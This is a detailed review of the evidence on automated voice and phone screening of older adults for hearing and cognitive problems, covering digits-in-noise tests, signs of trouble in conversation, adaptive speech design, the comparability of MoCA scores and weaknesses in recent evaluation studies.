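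Ooster and colleagues excluded two people with moderate hearing loss from the analysis. Recognition errors were very frequent for one, and the other spoke so softly that the program stopped several times. Both completed a second session normally, which suggests that practice helps. But a one-off screening call has no second session, and a user at home would not have the supervisor who was in the room during the laboratory sessions.

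In *Digits-In-Noise Hearing Test Using Text-to-Speech and Automatic Speech Recognition*, Fatehifar, Munro and colleagues (2025) built a digits test in Manchester with a synthetic voice and spoken answers. They gave it to 31 adults, 10 of them with hearing loss, and compared it with two conventional versions: one that used a keyboard, and an independent test in which people clicked on digits with a mouse.

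| Comparison | Average difference | Range containing about 95% of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Voice-operated test and independent test | −1.3 dB | ± 4.9 dB around the average |
| Keyboard test and independent test (one outlier removed) | −0.2 dB | ± 4.4 dB |
| Voice-operated test, taken twice | −1.0 dB | ± 5.7 dB |
| Independent test, taken twice | −0.4 dB | ± 3.8 dB |

The voice-operated test agreed with the independent test almost as well as the keyboard version did, but its results varied more from one attempt to the next. A person's threshold could change by nearly 7 decibels on a second attempt. On the Dutch test, the average thresholds of people with normal hearing and people with hearing loss differed by 7.6 decibels, so a single attempt could put some people in the wrong category.

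Strong accents caused much of the extra variation. Participants could have any first language, and the recogniser sometimes transcribed correct answers as wrong ones, which made the person's hearing look worse. When the researchers excluded seven people with high recognition error rates, the range narrowed to ± 3.8 decibels, the same as for the independent test. A health service cannot exclude people with strong accents, so the range for all participants is the safer guide to how that version would perform.

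A better speech recogniser could solve much of this problem. Fatehifar and colleagues later ran the recordings through Whisper, and the average share of wrong answers caused by recognition errors fell from 14.9% to 1.5%. Whisper was too slow for them to use during the test itself.

NIHR Manchester BRC's *AI-powered automated hearing test okayed by scientists* presents the test as one that people can take at home in 10 minutes, but notes that it needs larger trials and an easier interface. The experiment took place in a sound-treated booth with calibrated headphones, so it provides no direct evidence of how the test performs in a home with background noise, such as a radio.

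### Making hearing tests for more languages

A digits test works best if all the digits are equally easy to understand in noise. Developers usually record a trained speaker, play each digit to listeners with normal hearing, and then adjust its volume. This takes time and money, which helps explain why many languages have no such test.

Polspoel, Moore and colleagues, in *Automatic development of speech-in-noise hearing tests using machine learning* (2025), automated both steps with a method called Aladdin. Google's text-to-speech program generates the digits, and a speech recogniser designed to imitate human hearing works out how much to adjust each one. The researchers estimate that a Dutch test with unadjusted digits would need about three times as many presentations to be equally precise.

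Researchers made Dutch and English hearing tests and gave them to 28 young adults with normal hearing and 20 people with hearing loss. Both tests detected everyone who had hearing loss in their better ear and correctly cleared 84% of the others. Conventional tests also detected everyone and cleared 87%, which was one more person.

These results probably overstate the accuracy of both kinds of test. The group with normal hearing averaged 25 years old and the group with hearing loss averaged 59, and it is easier to tell such different groups apart than to classify 75-year-olds with borderline hearing. A perfect detection rate in 17 people is also compatible with a true sensitivity of about 80%. Still, Aladdin could make it much cheaper to offer migrants a hearing test in their first language, if good synthetic speech exists in that language.

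The most encouraging evidence from ordinary clinics comes from Chile. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Acceptability of a Mobile Health Hearing Screening Program* (Retamal-Walter, 2026) reports that a smartphone app identified 9 in 10 older people with mild hearing loss and almost everyone with moderate loss, better than standard check-ups or asking patients about their hearing. Nursing staff gave the test in standard examination rooms, so the result is stronger evidence for using an app with help from staff than for an unsupervised test by phone.

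### Can a hearing test mistake poor memory for poor hearing?

To pass a digits-in-noise test, a person has to understand the instructions and remember three digits for a few seconds. Understanding speech in noise also depends on the brain. *Auditory-cognitive contributions to speech-in-noise perception determined with structural equation modelling* (Benzaquén, Çolak and colleagues, 2025) explains that hearing thresholds alone cannot fully account for this ability. A poor result could therefore come partly from cognitive decline, which the service is meant to assess separately.

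This problem may be manageable in people with mild impairment. In the memory-clinic study that AMJ describes, people with MCI did about as well on a speech-in-noise test as people with normal cognition. *Test-Retest Reliability of Audiometric Assessment in Individuals With Mild Dementia* reports that hearing tests gave similarly consistent results in people with and without mild dementia. The sample was small, and the tests were done in a quiet booth. Consistency also doesn't prove accuracy, because someone who forgets the third digit every time would consistently score poorly.

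People can fail tests of other abilities for more than one reason too. If a tablet shows a short word for the person to read aloud, someone who fails may be unable to see it or unable to read. Showing the word in larger letters would help separate the two causes. On an ordinary phone call, a service can only ask people about their sight and reading.

### Signs in the conversation

A system could also look for signs of trouble during the assessment, without adding a test. One sign is what linguists call "other-initiated repair", in which a listener signals a problem and leaves the speaker to fix it. The listener might ask "pardon?", ask a narrower question such as "which medicines?", or check an interpretation, as in "do you mean this year?". The wording gives a clue to the problem, since a person who asks "which medicines?" has evidently heard part of the question.

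*Mm, Wat?* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2025) presents a model trained to detect such requests in Dutch conversations between 19 pairs of people describing unusual objects to each other. The model used both the words and features of the voice, such as pitch and pauses. It found 96% of the requests, and 93% of the turns it flagged were requests.

A live health call would be much harder, for several reasons:

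- Only 10 of the 293 requests were open ones like "pardon?", so the experiment says little about the type most relevant to hearing loss.
- People had transcribed the conversations by hand and marked the questions, whereas a live system would depend on speech recognition.
- The model also used what people said after the request, which a live system would not yet have.
- The researchers balanced the data so that requests and ordinary turns were about equally common.

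Requests for repair are much rarer in ordinary conversation, so a larger share of alarms would be false. The published figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 7% of ordinary turns. If 20 of every 1,000 turns in a set of calls were repair requests, the model would find about 19 of them but also flag about 69 ordinary turns, so nearly four in five alarms would be false.

In a follow-up study, *Do Visual Features Improve Other-Initiated Repair Detection?*, Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2026) added facial expressions, gaze and gestures to the model, which improved detection in both Dutch and French conversations. They cite research suggesting that raised eyebrows can signal trouble hearing and a furrowed brow trouble understanding. A system can't see either expression on a phone call, and a camera in the home would raise further privacy concerns.

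Other possible signs are slow replies, off-topic answers and low recognition confidence, which is the recogniser's estimate of how likely its transcript is to be right. Low confidence shows that the software is having trouble recognising the person's speech. Software can also try to identify the person's dialect, which could help a service choose a suitable recogniser. Neither recognition confidence nor a dialect label shows whether the person understands the synthetic voice.

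There is little evidence that these methods can identify the cause of a problem in older users. Neither of Ngo and colleagues' experiments focused on older people. *Evaluating Older Users' Experiences with Commercial Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that older people pause longer and more often and correct themselves more often, so thresholds based on younger adults could produce too many alarms.

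### Why the same sign can have several causes

Even a system that correctly detected every "pardon?" could not identify why the user said it. The table shows that four different problems can produce similar signs.

| Sign | Hearing loss | Dialect or language mismatch | Unfamiliar device | Cognitive decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated "pardon?" | Missed the words | Did not know a word in the question | Was not expecting the device to speak | Forgot the question |
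| Slow reply | Was working out what the voice said | Was searching for the standard word | Did not know when to talk | Was struggling to recall the answer |
| Off-topic answer | Misheard the question | Gave a relevant answer that the recogniser got wrong | Was still answering the previous question | Lost track of the topic |
| Low recognition confidence | Spoke unusually loudly | Used unfamiliar sounds or words | Sat too far from the microphone | Left words or sentences unfinished |

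In *Understanding Barriers and Design Opportunities to Improve Healthcare and QOL* (2021), a nurse describes a patient who is hard of hearing and phones about once a week to discuss the same medicines. He may not have heard the answers, or he may have forgotten them. The nurse attributes the calls to his hearing loss, but he could also have a memory problem.

Li, Lai and colleagues (2022) explain in *Alzheimer's Dementia Detection through Spontaneous Dialogue with Proactive Robotic Listeners* that people with Alzheimer's disease tend to speak less as the disease progresses, which causes dialogue to break down. A system that treated every breakdown as an access problem could therefore discard useful evidence of dementia.

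The software may also be at fault. Eight of the ten studies that Klaassen and colleagues reviewed reported functional errors, such as timeouts or different responses to the same question. A person who repeats an answer after an unexplained silence may be responding sensibly.

### How much does "pardon?" reveal?

A system needs information about a person's hearing before it can interpret repeated use of "pardon?" during an assessment. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 older people take a voice assessment and the system records who says it repeatedly.

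| Group | People | Chance of repeated "pardon?" | People who say it repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing loss only | 350 | 60% | 210 |
| Cognitive impairment only | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Both | 80 | 80% | 64 |
| Neither | 520 | 10% | 52 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 351 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability of impairment (I) among people who show the sign (S):

P(I | S) = P(S | I) × P(I) / P(S)

If the system has no information about a user's hearing, the sign raises the probability of cognitive impairment from 13% (130 of 1,000 people) to 25% (89 of the 351 people who show the sign). The 25% is an average, and the probability differs greatly between people who hear well and people who don't.

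Among the 570 people who hear well, 50 (9%) are cognitively impaired. Of the 77 of these people who repeatedly say "pardon?", 25 (32%) are impaired. Saying this repeatedly is informative in this group because impaired people are five times as likely to do it as unimpaired people (50% versus 10%).

Among the 430 people with hearing loss, 80 (19%) are cognitively impaired. Of the 274 in this group who repeatedly say "pardon?", 64 (23%) are impaired. Repeatedly saying "pardon?" barely changes the probability of impairment because most people with hearing loss do it, whether or not they are impaired.

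Asking about hearing would help but still leave many mistakes. Suppose a third of the people with hearing loss say they hear well, as in the English survey, and everyone with good hearing answers correctly. About 168 people would say they hear well but repeatedly ask "pardon?". More than half of them, about 91, would have hearing loss. Their probability of cognitive impairment would be about 28%, fairly close to the 32% for people who really hear well. The bigger problem is that the service could give those 91 people a spoken memory test without knowing that they may not hear it properly.

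Clearer sound would also make the sign more informative. If better audio reduced the chance of repeatedly saying "pardon?" to 20% for people with hearing loss alone and 60% for people with both conditions, the sign would raise the probability of impairment in people with hearing loss from 19% to 41%.

These percentages are invented, and real ones would vary with age, the phone line and the synthetic voice. Adding more signs would not necessarily help, because slow replies and off-topic answers can also come from mishearing, so a person with hearing loss may show all three signs. Asking the person to repeat a short question is more useful. If they repeat it correctly but their answer is still off-topic, mishearing is a less likely explanation.

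### Consent, privacy and wrong labels

A person can refuse a hearing test or a question about hearing, but they may never find out if software infers hearing loss during a call about falls. The same recording could also suggest that they have trouble reading, grew up in another country or are losing their memory, although they agreed only to answer questions about falls.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data about health and racial or ethnic origin. A record of hearing loss is health data, and a dialect label could reveal a person's ethnic background. Illiteracy is not a separate protected category, but someone who has hidden it from their family can find it just as sensitive.

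Getting valid consent can be difficult for the same reasons as the assessment. Someone who cannot hear a recorded privacy notice may say "yes" to end it, and a letter doesn't help a person who cannot read. A service could begin with a short request such as "May I check that you can hear me clearly?", which is easy to understand and to refuse. It should ask for separate consent before analysing a person's speech for signs of dementia.

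A wrong label can lead to patronising treatment. In the invented example, a system that treated everyone who repeatedly said "pardon?" as hard of hearing would be wrong about 77 of 351 people, or 22%. It might speak loudly and slowly to a woman whose only problem was a poor phone line, or use childish vocabulary with a retired teacher because of his accent. The objection appears in the title of an interview study with older adults, "Alexa, I Do Not Want to Be Patronized", which *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) cites.

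Wrong labels can also delay a diagnosis. If the report lists "probable hearing loss", a clinician may blame a low memory score on poor hearing and not investigate further. Of the 77 people with the wrong label in the example, 25 have cognitive impairment.

Even a correct result needs careful wording. *Hearing screening for healthy aging* describes the harms of hearing screening as low but notes that it can increase anxiety. A caller who expected questions about falls may be upset to hear that they "failed" a hearing test. It would be kinder, and more accurate for a quick screen, to say that they had trouble following speech in noise and could benefit from a full hearing test.

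Services can reduce these risks by deleting inferences when the call ends and, with the person's consent, storing only what they reported or a test measured. A clinician can judge how much weight to give an entry such as "digits-in-noise test by phone, −2 decibels, one attempt". The label "hearing impaired" alone could be based on a careful test or on two requests to repeat a question.

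## What can adaptive design repair, and are the scores still comparable?

Adaptive design can help many people hear the questions, keep up with them and finish their answers. Most adaptations don't change what the answers to a questionnaire mean, but some change what a cognitive test measures, so the test's usual cut-off no longer applies. Most evidence on individual adaptations comes from small trials without a control group or from listeners with normal hearing, so it is more useful for choosing what to try than for predicting how much each change will help.

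### A louder or clearer voice

Turning up the volume is the simplest adaptation, but a small loudspeaker limits how much this helps. In *Industry case studies of adapting TTS for smooth interactions*, Tuttösí, Ferrier-Barbut and colleagues (2026) describe a talking robot at Lyon airport that people struggled to hear over the crowd even at full volume, when its loudspeakers began to distort. The researchers know of no commercial text-to-speech system that reliably adapts its voice to the listener or the surroundings.

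People who talk in a noisy place also raise their pitch and put more energy into high frequencies, which phoneticians call greater vocal effort. In *Towards Adaptable and Intelligible Speech Synthesis in Noisy Environments*, Marcinek, Beskow and Gustafson tested whether a synthetic voice could do the same. They had it imitate clips from *Legally Blonde* and *Pulp Fiction* of two actors growing steadily more forceful. They then mixed the synthetic sentences with 12 kinds of background noise and played 88,020 recordings to a speech recogniser.

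Greater vocal effort improved intelligibility by up to 30% in the worst conditions, and helped most against competing voices. The advantage shrank once the voice was more than about 6 decibels louder than the noise. Thirty-five people with normal hearing also understood the more forceful voices better in some kinds of noise, although they could replay each clip freely.

The researchers scaled the noise to match each voice, so the gain came from qualities other than loudness, including stronger high frequencies. Hearing loss and phone lines both weaken those frequencies, so older callers may benefit less. A kitchen assistant that Marcinek and colleagues are building for older people would be a more relevant test. It switches to a more forceful voice when it detects a noisy fan or appliance.

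### Slower speech

Tuttösí and colleagues also took their robots to a care home in the United States. On the first visits, almost all the residents said the robots talked too fast. The team slowed the voice to 80% of its normal speed and returned to talk with 27 residents, whose average age was 83.5.

Far fewer residents had trouble understanding the slower voice, but some still found it too fast, and others found it too high-pitched or too quiet. The team had changed the volume and pitch as well as the speed, and did not measure how many words people understood. Several of the researchers work for Enchanted Tools, which makes the robots.

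Slowing all of the speech can also do harm. In the team's earlier research with second-language listeners, it improved comprehension somewhat but caused errors in particular words and made listeners like the voice less. Slowing only selected words and sounds improved comprehension and kept the voice respectful.

The team added this selective slowing to the robot, along with spoken commands for "slower", "faster", "louder" and "softer". They then took the robot to a home for adults with disabilities, where at least 15 residents talked to it and none seemed to have trouble understanding it. These residents were a different group from the care-home residents, so the changes may not explain the better result.

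### Text, time and shorter questions

Captions could help people who can see well but miss some of the spoken words. A system can make them without speech recognition, because it already has the text of its questions. There is little evidence for captions. One woman in Cuadra and colleagues' tablet trial used the written question to check what she had heard. *Evaluation of the efficacy of hearing aids in older adults*, a study plan, proposes presenting the spoken items of the MoCA in writing as well. For phone calls, a service could post the questions in advance.

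A voice agent that waits longer before responding gives slow speakers more time to finish. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) set their agent, ARC, to respond after three seconds of silence. Eighty people aged 65 to 80 used it on tablets and generally rated it favourably. The researchers did not compare different waits, so the trial does not show how many interruptions this setting prevented.

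An average six-minute session included about ten turns by the user, so the three-second waits took up only about half a minute. But three seconds can seem long after a simple "no", so a system could wait briefly after a yes-or-no question and longer after an open one. In a one-minute animal-naming task, it doesn't need to detect the end of the answer and can keep the microphone open for the full minute.

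In the American care home, the robot interrupted and misunderstood people because they spoke slowly. At the home for adults with disabilities, an operator could press "hold" to stop the robot's speech recogniser from responding too early. This improved the conversation but did not solve the problem, and someone had to monitor the conversation.

Shorter questions give respondents less to remember. ARC used short turns and simple language, but Viranda and colleagues did not test these separately either. Splitting a long question into two creates a risk, because a wrong "no" to the first part makes the system skip the second. Wrongly skipped questions were among the most common errors in the tablet trial.

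### Reading answers back

A system can repeat an answer and ask whether it is right, as in "You take two tablets a day. Is that correct?" If the software records 6% of answers wrongly and people correct four out of five of these errors when they hear them, only 1.2% would still be wrong.

The real benefit could be smaller. Someone who misheard the question may also mishear the confirmation, and the system may take a polite "ok" as agreement. Confirming 50 answers would also add 50 exchanges to the call. A service could save time by confirming only answers with low recognition confidence and the most important ones, such as those about doses and falls.

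People could also confirm an answer without speech recognition, by tapping the screen as they do with ASCAPE-HS or by pressing a key on the phone.

### A local or familiar voice

A voice with a local accent might be easier for people to follow, and local words in the script could help them understand the questions. A system could also accept "aye" as "yes" without retraining its recogniser. An imitation of a local accent could sound mocking, but accepting more answers is unlikely to offend anyone.

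*Wellness Calls for Older Adults Using Cloned Familiar Voices* (Noufi and Ravi, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. In this pilot, an AI agent called people in an imitation of a voice they knew. Participants reported friction over whose voice it was, but not over the agent's personality or memory. Self-reported loneliness did not change significantly. The pilot had no control group and did not test comprehension, so it leaves open whether a regional voice could help people understand health questions.

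### Handing over to a person

Some people will not be able to use the system even after these changes, so a service also needs staff who can take over. CLOVA CareCall, a Korean service from Naver, phones older people who live alone and sends reports to staff at the institution that registered them. According to *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression*, it had about 30,000 users at 140 institutions in March 2025. If one user in 20 needed staff to follow up after a round of calls, there would be 1,500 follow-ups, an average of about 11 per institution.

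The rules for handing over to staff depend on the danger. Asia Business Daily reports that in Yangcheon, a district of Seoul, the service calls twice more at ten-minute intervals if someone doesn't answer, then sends staff to the home. The rural Korean smart-speaker programme waits three days by default before flagging someone. A ten-minute rule is better for finding someone who has collapsed, but it also means staff will visit people who didn't hear the phone.

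Neither rule covers a person who answers the phone but cannot follow the questions. A service could offer to transfer the call after two failed attempts at the same question. This would have helped the widow in the tablet trial whose answer the recogniser kept getting wrong. The handover should give a specific reason, such as "could not hear the questions at full volume", rather than just "incomplete", so that a nurse can prepare.

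If a person takes over from the AI during a memory test, they should normally start again with a different word list, because the caller has already practised the first one. They may also need to see the caller face to face, since ringing back on the same poor line does not remove the main barrier.

A service can also try to avoid failed calls. *Typologies of older adult engagement with AI check-in calls* analysed calls to 2,727 CareCall users in a rural area over three months and found six types of user. The researchers argue that services should check whether the calls suit a person before relying on them.

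### Who should choose the adaptation?

Letting people choose accommodates their widely varying preferences. The care-home residents could not change the robot's volume themselves, and Tuttösí and colleagues concluded that users need control over the voice. However, people may not know they can ask for a change, or may not notice they need one. Spoken commands can also fail because people with MCI may forget them and the recogniser may misrecognise speech in a weak voice or a strong dialect.

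A system that adapts by itself can help people who never ask for help, but it can make the wrong adjustment. The robot had a "noisy mode", which slowed the voice and raised its pitch by just under a semitone as the volume went up. In early demonstrations, this mode made the robot easier to understand in noise, and nobody complained about the pitch. When the team used it away from noise, to make the robot louder for people with comprehension difficulties, some found the voice too high.

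In a cognitive test, automatic adaptation can also hide the condition the test is meant to detect. Suppose a system slows down whenever a person gets two answers wrong. People with memory problems will get this help more often than healthy people, so the difference between the two groups' scores will shrink.

One compromise is to choose the settings before the scored part begins. The system could play a sentence, offer to make it louder, and ask the person to repeat a short phrase. It would then keep the settings fixed and record them with the score. During a questionnaire, it could offer changes at any time.

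### Which adaptations change a cognitive test?

An adaptation restores access if it helps a person receive the same task as everyone else. Louder sound and larger print usually do this. Other adaptations make the task easier, harder or different. The table applies this distinction to a test in which people hear a list of words and recall it minutes later.

| Adaptation | Effect on the word-recall test |
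|---|---|
| Louder sound or less background noise | Same task |
| Larger print or captions for the instructions | Same task |
| A clearer voice or a local accent | Probably the same task, if the words and pace stay the same |
| A longer wait for answers | Doubtful |
| Shorter instructions | Doubtful |
| Transfer to a person | Doubtful |
| Playing the list again | Different task |
| Playing the list more slowly | Different task |
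| Showing the words on a screen | Different task |
| Reading the recalled words back | Different task |

Playing the list again gives the person another chance to learn it. Playing it more slowly leaves more time to rehearse each word, but the person must also remember the first words for longer, so the score could go up or down. Reading back the words the person has recalled reminds them what they have already said and may prompt them to continue.

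Showing the words replaces listening with reading. This may have little effect on scores in some tests, since people with mild hearing loss in Kim and colleagues' study had about the same average score on the spoken and written MMSE. But similar averages do not mean that each person would get the same score on both.

Giving people longer to answer can affect a memory test. If the system waits three seconds longer after each of 20 answers between the word list and the recall question, the person has an extra minute in which to forget the words. Designers can avoid this by starting the recall task at a fixed time after the word list. Instructions can be shortened if they keep every rule, but leaving out "in any order" could make a person try unnecessarily to recall the words in sequence.

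A local voice can also make scores less comparable if it changes the vocabulary. Pronouncing "church" with a Scottish accent keeps the same word, but replacing it with "kirk" may make the item easier or harder to remember.

Scores may not be comparable when a person takes over from the automated system, because a live examiner may speak more clearly, give encouragement or respond to a puzzled look. The result can be fairer, but anyone comparing it with an earlier automated score would need to know that the examiner had changed.

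Misheard words are the hardest case for adaptive design. *Considering age-related hearing loss in neuropsychological practice* gives the example of a person who repeats "wave" instead of "cave" while learning a list. Correcting the mistake gives them extra exposure to one word, but ignoring it can make their memory look worse than it is. A system could follow the standard procedure and record the mishearing so that a clinician can take it into account.

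### What happened when researchers removed the hearing items

One possible adaptation is to remove the questions that depend on hearing. *The Montreal Cognitive Assessment After Omission of Hearing-Dependent Subtests* (AlYawer, Pichora-Fuller and Phillips, 2019) examined how this affects the MoCA, using results from the test's original validation study, which included 90 healthy people, 94 with MCI and 93 with mild Alzheimer's disease. Everyone had taken the full test, and the researchers recalculated the scores without four parts: delayed recall of words, digit span, listening for a particular letter, and sentence repetition.

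These four parts are worth 10 of the 30 points. The researchers adjusted the cut-off in two ways. An absolute adjustment subtracts the 10 missing points, which lowers the cut-off from 26 to 16. A proportional adjustment keeps the cut-off at the same share of the maximum score, which lowers it to about 17.3.

The full test had a sensitivity of 90% for MCI and a specificity of 87%. Without the four parts, sensitivity fell to 43% with the absolute adjustment and 56% with the proportional one. Delayed recall accounted for most of the loss. When AlYawer and colleagues removed only the other three parts and used the proportional adjustment, sensitivity was 94% but specificity fell to 71%.

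An invented example shows how both errors can arise. A healthy woman loses four points, all in delayed recall. A man with MCI loses five points in delayed recall and two in tasks that do not depend on hearing.

| | Full test | All four parts removed | Delayed recall kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum score | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Proportional cut-off | 26 | 17.3 | 21.7 |
| Healthy woman | 26, passes | 20, passes | 21, fails |
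| Man with MCI | 23, fails | 18, passes | 18, fails |

Removing all four parts hides most of the man's difficulty. Delayed recall shows it if that part is kept, but the woman loses the easy points from the other parts that offset her four mistakes.

In a group of 1,000 people of whom 100 have MCI, the version that keeps delayed recall would find 94 of the 100, compared with 90 for the full test, but it would wrongly flag 261 people, compared with 117. Changing the cut-off would alter the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it could not recover the information in the deleted questions.

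The study measured what the deleted questions contribute, but it didn't measure how well the shorter test works for people with hearing loss. The full test's specificity is probably below 87% for them, because some fail it through mishearing. Removing the hearing items could therefore reduce accuracy for them less than these figures suggest. The shorter test was better at finding more advanced disease, and sensitivity for Alzheimer's disease stayed relatively high in every version.

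Researchers can report both the usual MoCA score and the 20-point score. The Norwegian study *Hearing loss, hearing aid use, and performance on the Montreal cognitive assessment* gave everyone the full MoCA and calculated both. A clinic could do the same, but a large difference between the scores would not prove that hearing loss caused it, since early Alzheimer's disease also affects delayed recall.

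### Replacing the items instead

The MoCA-H, a version for people with hearing loss, replaces the spoken items with visual ones. *Development and validation of the Montreal cognitive assessment* reports a trial with 159 people with hearing impairment, of whom 83 had dementia. The area under the curve for detecting dementia was 0.973, close to perfect. But dementia is much easier to detect than MCI, so the result does not show that the MoCA-H outperforms the full MoCA for early decline.

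The developers gave both the old and new versions to 97 people with normal hearing to check whether the items were equivalent, and set a separate cut-off of 24 or below for dementia. Translation also raises the question of equivalence. Völter, Fricke and colleagues tested the German version separately in *Validation of the German Montreal-Cognitive-Assessment-H for hearing-impaired* (2023) because the MoCA is known to perform differently across languages.

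A tablet could show the visual items, but a designer who made further changes, such as reading them aloud, would need to check the cut-off again.

### Can a language model reword the questions?

Rewording a factual questionnaire usually does little harm. If someone doesn't understand "Have you fallen in the past year?", the software can reword it as "Have you slipped, tripped or ended up on the floor since last Christmas?" The answer remains useful as long as the new question covers the same events and roughly the same period. "Have you had any bad falls lately?" is a poor substitute because it leaves out minor falls and "lately" could mean last week.

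Mood questionnaires leave less room for changes because they add the answers into a score. If the software changes "Are you basically satisfied with your life?" to "Are you feeling happy today?", a person may answer differently even though their mood has not changed. The original cut-off would then be less reliable.

In cognitive tests, even friendly improvisation by a language model can change the result. If the model suggests "Think of farm animals" during the animal-naming task, it gives the person a clue. Saying "Nearly right!" prompts the person to try again. If the model rewords a sentence that the person has to repeat, it replaces the test item with a new one of unknown difficulty. Two people with equally good memories could then get different scores because of what the model said.

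Viranda and colleagues measured how closely ARC followed its instructions. ARC used GPT-4o Realtime, an OpenAI speech-to-speech model from December 2024, so current models may do better. The 80 participants completed six kinds of session. Two were check-ins about mood and everyday memory. These drew on standard questionnaires but let the model word the questions. The other four covered memory strategies, reminiscence, social life and physical health.

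ARC completed about 95% of the required steps in the check-ins and covered 91% to 92% of the required content. In the physical-health sessions, it covered only 54% of the content. The participants still rated ARC favourably overall, and Viranda and colleagues point out that a coherent conversation can hide an omission.

Even 91% coverage of the required content could be too low for a scored test. That content did not correspond exactly to individual questions, but losing 9% of a 15-question mood scale would mean missing one or two questions, which could decide whether a person near the cut-off gets a follow-up.

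ARC also deviated from its instructions in about 10% of its turns, and in most kinds of session it did so more often later in the session. A language model labelled the turns, and the researchers treat this result as exploratory because these labels were less reliable than those for omissions. If the pattern is real, a long assessment would be riskier than a short one. Jo, Epstein and colleagues found a related problem with an earlier version of CareCall, where free conversation made it harder to meet public-health needs.

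Adapting to the person did not seem to make ARC leave things out. Coverage was not significantly higher or lower in sessions that drew more on a participant's history. This is weak evidence, because ARC adapted very little to individuals, and it adapted the subject matter rather than the speed or difficulty. Viranda and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which parts of a session may vary and which must stay the same.

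For a cognitive test, designers can build that division into the software. A language model can greet the person, explain the purpose and help them set the volume. Ordinary code then plays fixed recordings of the test items in a fixed order and applies the test's rule on repetition. If someone asks to hear a digit string again and the rule forbids it, the system can explain this kindly, continue with the next item and record the request for the clinician.

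## What would show that a voice screening tool works for these users?

A convincing study would recruit enough people with each communication barrier, count those who could not finish the screening, and compare the tool's results with an examination that is fair to them. Four recent studies of conversational or voice-based tools fall well short of this, because all are small and none reports accuracy separately for people with hearing loss, poor sight, a dialect or little schooling.

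### Who took part in recent studies?

GRACE is a conversational AI platform that gives geriatric assessments, intended mainly for use before cancer treatment. Researchers compared it with clinicians' assessments of 70 adults aged 65 and over. The ASCO Post's *The 2026 ASCO Annual Meeting Geriatric Oncology Update* reports a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 94%. The detailed results, which include a confidence interval for each topic, give overall figures of 72% and 96%. These are better to cite, although the difference is too small to matter.

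The GRACE researchers recruited people through UCLA's online patient portal and at senior living centres. People who use a portal can usually read and go online, so recruiting through one would probably miss many people with limited digital literacy. In a Brazilian study of remote geriatric assessment, also described in The ASCO Post, 63% of patients had limited digital literacy. It is also unclear from the published summaries of GRACE whether participants spoke or typed.

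Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, tested a voice agent that interviews people with suspected dementia to help specialists reach a diagnosis. The 30 participants came from a specialist clinic and had to hear and speak well enough for a spoken interview, with hearing aids if necessary. All had at least 12 years of schooling. A laptop showed a live transcript, which could help someone who missed a word. The researchers eventually want to offer the interview by phone, where callers would not have the transcript.

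The highest reported accuracy, 95%, comes from *Utility of artificial intelligence-based conversation voice analysis for detecting cognitive decline* (Kuroda, Ono and colleagues, 2025), which used a minute of conversation. The researchers trained a classifier on recordings of 263 patients at a Japanese memory clinic and tested it on 20 others. Examiners talked to the patients face to face in a quiet room, and everyone spoke standard Japanese. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how well the classifier would work with dialects.

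*Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults* (Gautam, Sargent and colleagues, October 2026) analysed typed chatbot interviews with 153 Americans aged 55 and over from Prolific, an online panel of research volunteers. Typing avoids speech recognition errors, so the results cannot show how a spoken version would perform. It also favours people who can read the questions and use a keyboard.

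The table shows which characteristics each study reported.

| Study | Hearing | Sight | Dialect | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Breithaupt and colleagues | Adequate hearing required, no test results | Not reported | Not reported | Average 15.6 years |
| Kuroda and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Standard Japanese only | Average 13.0 years (impaired) and 14.2 (unimpaired) in the test group |
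| Gautam and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Fluent English required, dialect not reported | Not reported |

The information on GRACE comes from short conference summaries, so a full paper may fill some of these gaps.

### Who dropped out or gave no clear answer?

Eleven of the 30 interviews in the study by Breithaupt and colleagues ended early. In seven, the agent mistook something a person said for a request to stop. Two patients gave up after more than an hour, and staff ended two interviews so that patients could get to their appointments. A weak voice or a strong dialect could make these errors more common, but the researchers don't report which patients the agent cut off.

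The study kept unfinished interviews in its analysis, which is good practice. It also recorded separately whether each symptom was present, absent, ambiguous, asked about but unanswered, or never discussed. But the agent's sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 100% cover only symptoms that reviewers could label as clearly present or absent. In the 25 agent interviews with a matching specialist interview, 285 of the 875 labels (33%) were ambiguous, unanswered or not discussed. The specialists left more symptoms undiscussed than the agent did, because they chose questions that seemed relevant to each patient.

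Gautam and colleagues recruited 170 people but excluded 17 who failed attention checks or gave incomplete data. Researchers often do this to remove careless volunteers from online panels. In a study of cognitive decline, however, people who lose track of the instructions may be the ones the tool is meant to find.

### What counted as the right answer?

A study can only measure a tool's errors by comparing its results with another judgement, usually called the reference standard. If a communication barrier affects both in the same way, they can agree and both be wrong.

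Kuroda and colleagues labelled patients as "declined" if they scored 23 or lower on the MMSE, which an examiner gives aloud. A cognitively healthy man with hearing loss might score 22 because he mishears several questions. If the classifier also flags him because the strain of listening makes him hesitate, the flag would count as correct in their study.

The labels also make the test easier than real screening. Of the 12 people labelled "normal" in the test group, seven had MCI and five had memory complaints but normal scores. The classifier's perfect specificity therefore came partly from clearing people whom many screening programmes want to find. The researchers say their classifier cannot detect mild decline.

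The classifier could have learned to treat signs of an old voice as signs of poor cognition. In the training recordings, the "declined" group was about six years older on average than the "normal" group (81.4 compared with 75.1) and had 1.4 fewer years of schooling. The age gap in the test group was smaller and not statistically significant, but that group had only 20 people, too few to rule out the problem.

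The reference standard in the dementia interview study partly depended on the agent. When the agent's interview and the specialist's disagreed about a symptom, reviewers read both transcripts and decided which was right. This can uncover symptoms that a specialist missed. It also makes a false positive unlikely to be recorded, because a convincing description given to the agent counts as evidence that the symptom exists. One reviewer, Breithaupt, had helped design the agent.

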